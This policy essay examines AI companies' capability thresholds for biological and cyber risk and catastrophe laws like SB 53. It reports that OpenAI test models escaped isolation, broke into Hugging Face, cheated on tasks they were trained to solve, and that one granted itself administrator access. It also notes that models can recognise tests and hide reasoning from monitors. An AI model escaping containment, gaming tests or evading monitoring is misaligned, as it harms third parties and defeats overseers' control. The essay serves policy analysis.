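The outcome could have been different under version 2.2. Anthropic could hardly have shown that a model near the threshold was well below it, so the old rule would have required it to act as though the model had crossed. The old threshold for state programmes also included "substantially accelerating existing processes", which sounds close to what Anthropic now says Mythos 5 can do for expert teams. Crossing that threshold was expected to require ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic never fully defined.

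In September 2026 Anthropic again placed a new model, Mythos 5.1, above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but criticised how Anthropic had decided this. Anthropic relied on subjective judgements from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

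The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test underestimated the model. Human participants had two or three hours, which the reviewers valued at $150 to $250 an hour, while the model had a budget of one million tokens, priced at $50. By the reviewers' estimate, the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They recommended testing with larger budgets and showing how the scores change. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not reported any independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, though it had given outside testers access to assess other risks.

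### Estimating the risk directly

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to assess the overall risk from its models in a Risk Report published every three to six months. This moves the policy some way from capability thresholds towards risk thresholds, though Anthropic hasn't set a numerical limit.

Mowshowitz relays the August report's estimates for novel weapons. For each well-resourced threat actor, Anthropic put the chance of an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates he quotes are 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such actors.

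The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Mowshowitz argues that even the top is too low, given the history of accidents with dangerous germs, and that a 2% chance per decade would already make this an extremely important risk. This wide range supports Koessler and colleagues' earlier advice that companies should not yet rely mainly on risk estimates. For instance, a limit of 1 in 1,000 per decade would fall well inside the range, so the estimates could not show whether Anthropic was meeting the limit.

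### The biology filter on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all questions about biology. If a classifier detected one, a less capable Claude model answered instead. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a narrower filter is hard to build because so much biology is dual-use. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. Waiting for a narrower filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including users with no interest in biology.

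On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower filter. The company had rewritten the rules that define forbidden content, listed harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions. But the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

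Bad intent is so rare that most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless, as in the earlier example of screening 10 million users. Suppose ten of a million biology requests are malicious, and the filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests and about ten malicious ones. Cutting false alarms by 85% would still leave about 1,500 harmless requests blocked.

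This does little harm to most people, since they still get an answer from a fairly capable model. But the errors aren't spread evenly across users. If the 10,000 blocked requests all came from 500 virologists who sent 20 each, the filter would block only 1% of harmless requests overall but still make the model useless to those virologists.

The 99% is also less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If each rewording of a request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. A real project would need answers to many requests, though, and dozens of blocked requests from one account should attract attention.

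Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case in the report that involved Fable or Mythos models was one of illicit distillation. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds.

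Anthropic accommodates professional researchers through trusted access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by November organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply for Mythos through a verification programme, while Fable 5.2 kept its strong biology safeguards. What someone may do therefore depends partly on who they are and why they want to do it, as with the purpose criterion for chemical weapons.

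### Learning from evidence or moving the line

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of what it learned. It says it could not have known in 2023 which tests would stop being informative, and it now considers lists of required safeguards for future models too rigid. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but became more positive after studying it. They think it is better for a company to be open about its constraints than to leave promises in its policy that it won't keep. They also relay an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

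Critics say Anthropic changes its thresholds when models reach them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He later complained that the new CB-2 covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and leaves out other ways it might help. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold. He thinks a company should honour its thresholds even when it believes a particular case shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

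The timing supports the critics to some extent. Anthropic reworded CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5 and announced that the model fell just short of the threshold. Under version 3.0, a model had to be able to "significantly help threat actors" to cross the threshold, and Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to that. It is not certain that the model would have crossed the earlier threshold, because version 3.0 also required the weapons to be far more damaging than COVID-19.

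But a company is most likely to discover flaws in a threshold when it tests a model close to it, so revisions made in good faith would come at much the same time. The May revision also lowered the level of harm required to meet the threshold while raising the level of ability required, which would be an odd choice if the aim were just to let a model through. The changes to Anthropic's duties are harder to explain by what it learned about biology. Anthropic more or less acknowledges that it dropped the promise to pause and the plan for ASL-4 because of competition and cost.

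Both sides can accept that Anthropic's actual decisions have been fairly cautious. Mowshowitz thinks it has mostly made good choices about what to release, and expects it to act on an obvious danger even if a model is technically below the threshold. But outsiders can no longer use the thresholds to predict what Anthropic will do. For example, Anthropic chose to block most of biology on Fable 5, though its policy on CB-2 did not require it to.

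One proposed remedy would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, because it is harder to show that a model has crossed CB-2 than to conclude that it hasn't. Anthropic can conclude that a model hasn't crossed CB-2 if it seems weak at a single step, but to conclude that it has, Anthropic needs evidence about the whole process from designing a weapon to spreading it, which it can't ethically test.

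Warning levels would instead depend on results a company can collect, such as how quickly a team finishes a task using the model or how often experts have to correct the model. The company would commit in advance to a response for each level. For example, it might promise to filter research biology if generalists using the model matched specialists in most trials. Under such a promise, the crop exercise might have required Anthropic to add the safeguards it added voluntarily.

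Such levels would need larger trials than Anthropic has run, since a result from six teams could easily change in a repeat of the exercise. Levels tied to separate steps could also miss a model that helps a little with every step, as in the invented attack on a hospital. And Anthropic could rewrite a warning level as it rewrote CB-2, because changes to the policy need only its board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

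## OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattack capability

Anthropic could only estimate how much its models would help someone make a biological weapon. Hacking is easier to test, because a developer can give a model real software in a laboratory and see whether it breaks in. OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking ability, and in September 2026 it announced that its model Astra had crossed the higher one.

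### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy that dates from December 2023, sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In general, a model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". For cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote two alternative tests for Critical, and a model needs to meet only one:

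| | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Protect the model from theft, guard against misuse before release, and guard against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use |
| Critical: exploit test | Find zero-day flaws and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human help | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
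| Critical: attack test | Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal | The same |

A hardened system is one whose owners have added strong defences, and a misaligned model is one that does things its developers and users did not intend.

A model could meet the exploit test by writing exploits for human criminals, without attacking anybody itself. It could meet the attack test without finding a new flaw, for example by combining known flaws in a new way to take over a bank's network. Like the hypothetical hospital threshold, the exploit test can't distinguish attackers from defenders.

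OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. It can then ask experts for a longer study. A group of senior staff weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw on them.

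In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog accused the company that month of breaking its own safety commitments with its latest coding model, and that OpenAI disputed the claim. The framework's wording on misaligned models is ambiguous. It requires safeguards against them for any High model in large-scale internal use, but describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI has set no threshold.

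### Astra in August and September 2026

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had not established that Astra met either test, but its framework also requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all work in which the model takes actions by itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

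On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts. The largest planned reinforcement learning run and many smaller jobs were still on hold. Monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

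OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. The last three rows come from Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
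| Breaking software like that used to confine models at OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Irregular's "Elite" challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

OpenAI's own experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

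It is debatable whether these results meet the literal wording of the exploit test, which requires "many" hardened systems. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's seven hardest challenges are too few to settle this, since a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time. Astra also scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but it had probably seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with a different one it had memorized.

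Given this doubt, OpenAI took the more cautious option. Anthropic had faced a similarly close call on biology with Mythos 5 and concluded that the model fell just short of the threshold.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with filters that block advanced cyber work for ordinary users. Vetted security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions through Daybreak, a trusted access programme. At first, Daybreak admitted only a small group of testers for the most advanced work.

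Astra is the best evidence so far that a harm-based threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI had a commercially valuable model and test results it could have disputed, but it delayed the model, paid for more monitoring and announced the problem publicly, citing a threshold it had written 16 months earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

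The threshold does not explain everything OpenAI did that summer, because some of its models had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July:

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Mainly the July break-in |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | The finding that Astra might be Critical |
| Monitored all of Astra's work with tools | The finding that Astra might be Critical |
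| Held back its largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Limited advanced cyber work to vetted users | Astra's cyber abilities |

Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. So the threshold probably extended an existing slowdown.

OpenAI also did less than its framework seems to require. When a model is Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it continued smaller-scale training throughout. OpenAI could reply that it had already specified the safeguards when it confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. That reading is reasonable, but the length of a halt would then depend on how quickly OpenAI can write its own standard.

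In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in happened while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test.

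According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the break-in, though Sol also took part. OpenAI (2026) described the research model as a prototype that it never intended to release and has since deactivated. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved, so models that OpenAI had not placed above that threshold caused the break-in.

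The framework had warned that a model rated High might get past the restrictions OpenAI uses to contain it, but the requirement addressing that risk applied to "large-scale internal deployment", which doesn't clearly include a test. The system that monitors models' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

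Staff had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another internal model, from the same family as Astra, gave itself administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

The models' ability explains only part of what happened. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The agents kept trying instead of giving up. This led to cheating, and OpenAI thinks its training had rewarded some of it.

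The agents also shared discoveries across tasks that they should have worked on separately, so together they could do more than any one of them alone. A threshold for a single model's ability can easily miss this. Criminals in the hypothetical hospital attack similarly split the steps among several models, but here no human divided the work.

OpenAI later found that giving a model the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around the test. A test of ability alone would not measure this difference.

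More capable models were not always more dangerous either. In a later test modelled on the incident, Sol without its production safeguards targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra, the better hacker, never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI cautions that models sometimes recognise tests, and it found Astra better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals.

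A defender of the framework could say that it was meant to prevent catastrophes and that this incident was not one. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customers lost none, and the damage was far below the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

A lower threshold would have ensured better monitoring, but it would not have revealed that OpenAI's training was teaching models to cheat. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol. This is still a capability threshold, but a lower one with duties that start earlier. OpenAI also concluded, I think rightly, that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", including stronger evidence throughout training that models behave as intended.

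The incident also shows that testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can itself cause harm. The developer has to remove some of the model's safeguards and encourage it to do the dangerous thing, and harm becomes more likely as models get better at hacking. Axios reported that Anthropic later found its own models had also breached real systems during tests.

### Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview

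Anthropic had restricted its Mythos Preview model for similar reasons in April 2026, though no threshold required it to. The model could find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, which sounds close to OpenAI's exploit test. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, for defensive work.

Anthropic stated in the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it assessed the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research, but not from cyberattacks. It judged each of the four risks to be low.

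In June Anthropic released a later model in two versions, the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. OpenAI then chose a very similar arrangement for Astra.

So a company can restrict a dangerous model without a threshold, which makes the Astra case weaker evidence that thresholds affect releases. OpenAI might well have limited Astra's release the same way without a "Critical" threshold. The framework probably made more difference during development. In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back training, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, Axios reported.

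A threshold also makes it harder for a company to quietly reverse a decision to restrict a model. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone the following week without breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. If OpenAI had done the same with Astra, it would have broken its own framework, and anyone could have pointed that out.

### From mathematics to weaker encryption

A company that looks for dangerous hacking skills may overlook a danger that comes from mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model worked for 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000.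 HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work needed to break a scheme, so halving the number of bits reduces that work by far more than half. For example, going from 128 bits to 64 would reduce it by a factor of $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion.

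HAWK was not yet in use, but on 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They told the US government before the public. They said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, which both companies plan to adopt by mid-2027. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

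OpenAI's tests for Critical are poorly suited to discoveries of weaknesses in encryption methods. Someone might later use such a weakness to attack thousands of systems, but it is not itself an exploit for a particular system. The cyber tests in Astra's system card mostly concern software flaws, and a model could do poorly on them and still be excellent at mathematics. A filter for hacking might also pass a request that reads like an algebra question.

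OpenAI could add a test for breaking encryption, but it tracks a danger only when it can already describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure the relevant ability. It will therefore tend to add such tests after somebody has found the route.

The same skill also protects people. Finding the weakness in HAWK before anyone relied on it was clearly useful, and $100,000 is far less than the cost of replacing a standard already in use. The companies' December findings give governments time to replace weak encryption before criminals find the same flaws. Even so, the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to the New York Times. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because no one can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

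### More attacks with old techniques

Most of the cyberattacks behind the 2026 increase required far less capability than Astra has. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's view that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

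Reported breaches have also risen in Japan. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many.

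Cheaper attempts can increase harm even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Suppose a criminal group has $10,000 to spend on attacks that cost $100 each and succeed 1% of the time. It can make 100 attempts and expect one success. If an AI model cuts the cost to $10, the group can make 1,000 attempts and expect ten successes. In the formula from Anterola and colleagues, the number of attempts $N$ has risen tenfold while the probability of success $P$ has stayed the same, so a test of how often the model succeeds would show no change.

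OpenAI's High threshold comes closer to covering this than Critical does, since it concerns removing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. But its main example is attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". If good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, most victims were probably not reasonably hardened, and a model below the High threshold may have been capable enough to attack them.

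The larger problem is that OpenAI's framework covers only OpenAI's models. Even a perfectly worded threshold would not stop anyone from using another company's open model. OpenAI looks for attackers who spread harmless-looking steps over several sessions or accounts on its own services, but it can't see the steps they carry out elsewhere.

A threshold for zero-day exploits is still useful despite these attacks, because good security practice stops old techniques but offers much less protection against a flaw nobody knows about. A criminal with Astra's full abilities could attack organisations that have done everything right. But the British report shows that cheap attacks can cause a lot of harm first, and a company that watches only for Critical abilities will miss them.

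### What blocking costs defenders

Defenders need many of the abilities that OpenAI blocks. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it document the flaws and write patches, then sent the findings to the software's maintainers.

OpenAI measured what its filters cost by comparing ordinary access to Astra with Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders:

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
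|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Authorised mock attacks | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

A defender without special access therefore loses almost all of Astra's help in proving that a flaw is serious. The export controls on intrusion software had obstructed the same kind of work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* acknowledges that the company's ordinary safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work".

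Hugging Face had a similar problem while under attack. Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face* reports that the incident was resolved with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because of limits on the leading models. The software developer Simon Willison saw this as evidence that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software (Willison (2026)). The attacking models had been running with reduced safeguards, so the restrictions hindered only the defenders.

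The filters do protect against people who would misuse Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of the time when tested with prompts designed to trick earlier models into giving forbidden help with hacking, while Sol refused 59% of the time. Anyone who got past these refusals would still face separate filters. Four outside companies tried to defeat the whole system and found no serious weakness, but OpenAI's own searches found some new tricks, which it then blocked.

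The best compromise is probably to give defenders access first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as "a defender's window", a brief period in which they may have the advantage. How much they gain from it depends on how thoroughly they can use it. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and criminals using a weaker model have an independent 20% chance of finding each flaw that remains:

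| Flaws fixed before criminals start looking | Chance that they find at least one |
|---|---|
| 0 | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% |
| 90 | 89% |
| 99 | 20% |

Fixing half the flaws barely helps, and even fixing 90 of them leaves the criminals likely to succeed. If access to Astra is too limited or too slow, defenders could fix most of the flaws and still gain little protection. Their chances are better when attackers need several flaws at once, as Astra did with the browser, because fixing any one of them can stop the attack.

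The case for blocking is strongest while criminals have nothing as good as Astra. OpenAI expects that other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its models showed in the Hugging Face incident. As that happens, filters on OpenAI's models will prevent fewer attacks but still inconvenience defenders.

The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI may do this only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Relaxing safeguards would help defenders, but the provision also brings back risk creep, because each company could cite the previous release to justify loosening its own safeguards.

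## Laws and policies that count deaths and dollars

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their thresholds for hacking and biology to prevent harm above a certain size. American lawmakers have similarly defined a catastrophe by how many people it kills or injures and how much property it destroys. California's legislature passed the first such bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

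These rules apply before anybody has died. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", and the law's figures determine which possible events count as catastrophic. Each developer then sets its own capability thresholds for those events.

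### Six definitions of a catastrophe

The main federal bill of 2026 is the FRONTIER Act. Two Republican congressmen, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed it on 23 July with Democratic support, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The table compares the bill's original text with the state laws, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (which defines "severe harm"), and the recommendations to governments that Anthropic (2026) published in June.

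| | Deaths or serious injuries | Money | Link between model and harm | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million or more | "Caused or materially enabled" | No |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Materially contribute" | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Materially contribute" | Yes |
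| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, ignoring falls in share value | "Materially contribute" | Yes |
| Anthropic's recommendations (June 2026) | "Significant"; a footnote recommends SB 53's definition | The same | "Materially contribute" | Only through SB 53's definition |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" (April 2025) | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | A plausible causal pathway "enabled by frontier AI" | No, but the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy |

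The three American texts with a threshold of 50 share almost all their wording. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the official text of the amended RAISE definitions, matches California's text nearly word for word.

The duties vary much more than the definitions. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their plans and report incidents. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add licensed outside assessors for the largest developers. The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any level of risk.

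### What the conditions exclude

In all three texts with a threshold of 50, the harm counts only if the model also gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evades its developer's or user's control. The FRONTIER Act describes the weapons help as "not publicly available" rather than expert, and adds cyber weapons.

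That addition fills a gap in the state laws. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, checks each step before approving the next, and 60 patients die. The attack probably doesn't count under SB 53, because the criminal oversaw the model and the model didn't help with any of the four listed kinds of weapon. An earlier draft would have covered it. In July 2025 the bill listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

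The wording on causation has become broader over time. A model might "materially contribute" to an attack by saving terrorists a month of work, even if they could have managed without it, in which case it would be harder to say that the model "enabled" the attack. New York's first version was narrower still. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), if a human inflicted the harm, it counted only if three things were true:

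1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
2. The human's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. Different design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The final version has no such test, so a developer must consider terrorists who use its model even if an attack isn't a probable consequence of releasing it.

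All the laws and bills exclude harm from information that is already public, but they define "public" differently. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, excluded information that an ordinary person could get from sources other than a *covered* model. The developer of a large model could therefore have argued that a smaller model, below the bill's compute threshold, already gave the same answer. SB 53 counts only sources other than foundation models, so developers can't use one model's answers to excuse another's.

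The money condition depends on what counts as property. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that bombs had gone off at the White House. The value of American shares fell by about $136 billion and recovered within minutes. If an AI model did the same today, the loss would not count under the FRONTIER Act, which excludes falls in the value of shares. The exclusion seems reasonable for a dip that lasts a few minutes, but it would also apply if the prices never recovered.

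Lawmakers also used actual harm to decide which incidents developers must report, a purpose it suits less well. SB 53 requires a report when loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that category would not cover the incident, though another, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, might. The July 2025 draft also covered loss of control that damaged property, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced covers any loss of control. A near miss can reveal a fault before it kills anyone, so there is a good case for making developers report near misses even under a law that is only about catastrophes.

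### 2,000 deaths, one at a time

The "single incident" condition probably excludes more harm than any of the death or dollar thresholds. Suppose an AI agent becomes good at breaking into insulin pumps. Over a year, 2,000 people who have never met each tell it to kill somebody they know. Each time, it finds the victim's pump, breaks in and delivers a fatal dose without further instructions.

The agent is committing murder through a cyberattack with no human oversight, which is the kind of conduct SB 53 describes. It kills 2,000 people in a year, 40 times the law's threshold of 50. But the threshold applies to each incident separately, and no incident has more than one victim, so the agent would not meet it even after ten years and 20,000 deaths.

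The next table compares these murders with a single attack in which an AI agent, again acting without oversight, shuts down a hospital and kills 60 patients. In this scenario, the attack seriously injures nobody else and causes little property damage.

| | 60 deaths in one attack | 2,000 deaths in separate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably counts, if 60 is "mass casualties" | Arguably counts |
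| RAISE Act, as first passed | Doesn't count: the bar was 100 | Counts, if the murders were foreseeable and preventable |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Doesn't count: the bar was more than 100 | Arguable, as a "course of conduct" |
| SB 53, final RAISE Act and FRONTIER Act | Counts | Doesn't count |

New York's amendment reversed the result in both columns. Lawmakers halved the number of victims required, which makes the law look stricter, but they also added the single-incident condition, which excluded the case with far more deaths.

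A prosecutor might argue that the release of the dangerous agent was the single incident, and a court could accept this because SB 53 doesn't define "incident". But the bill's history weakens the argument. In July 2025 the text read "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and by September only "single incident" remained. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists narrower definitions among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. A court would therefore have some reason to think the legislature meant to exclude harm that builds up over many events.

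Fraud shows the effect of the missing words more clearly. SB 53's list of crimes includes theft by false pretences. Suppose a model runs a romance scam by itself and takes $5,000 from each of 300,000 people, for a total of $1.5 billion. The word "scheme" would describe the whole operation, but each theft is far below $1 billion. Losses on this scale are realistic. The FBI received about 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or roughly $19,000 per complaint.

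### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The scam depends on the model's ability to persuade people, the ability AI companies have disagreed about most openly. The first version of OpenAI's framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, hacking and autonomy. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for everything else. In April 2025 it removed the persuasion category.

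OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. It doesn't say which of them persuasion fails, only that the category does "not fit the criteria". Taking them in turn suggests an answer:

- Plausible: there must be a causal pathway to severe harm. Persuasion has one. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that social media had played a determining role in spreading hatred in Myanmar, where soldiers had killed thousands of Rohingya. People wrote those posts, but a model could write more of them.
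- Measurable: tests must closely track the potential for the severe harm. Researchers can easily measure whether a message changes opinions, but it is much harder to tell whether changed opinions will lead to a massacre.
- Severe: the harm must reach the bar in the table above. The Myanmar killings would have done so.
- Net new: people must be unable to cause the harm with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale or cost. Propaganda is old, but a separate conversation with each of a million voters would have been very expensive in 2021.
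- Instantaneous or irremediable: people must feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right. Persuasion is slow, and voters can change their minds again.

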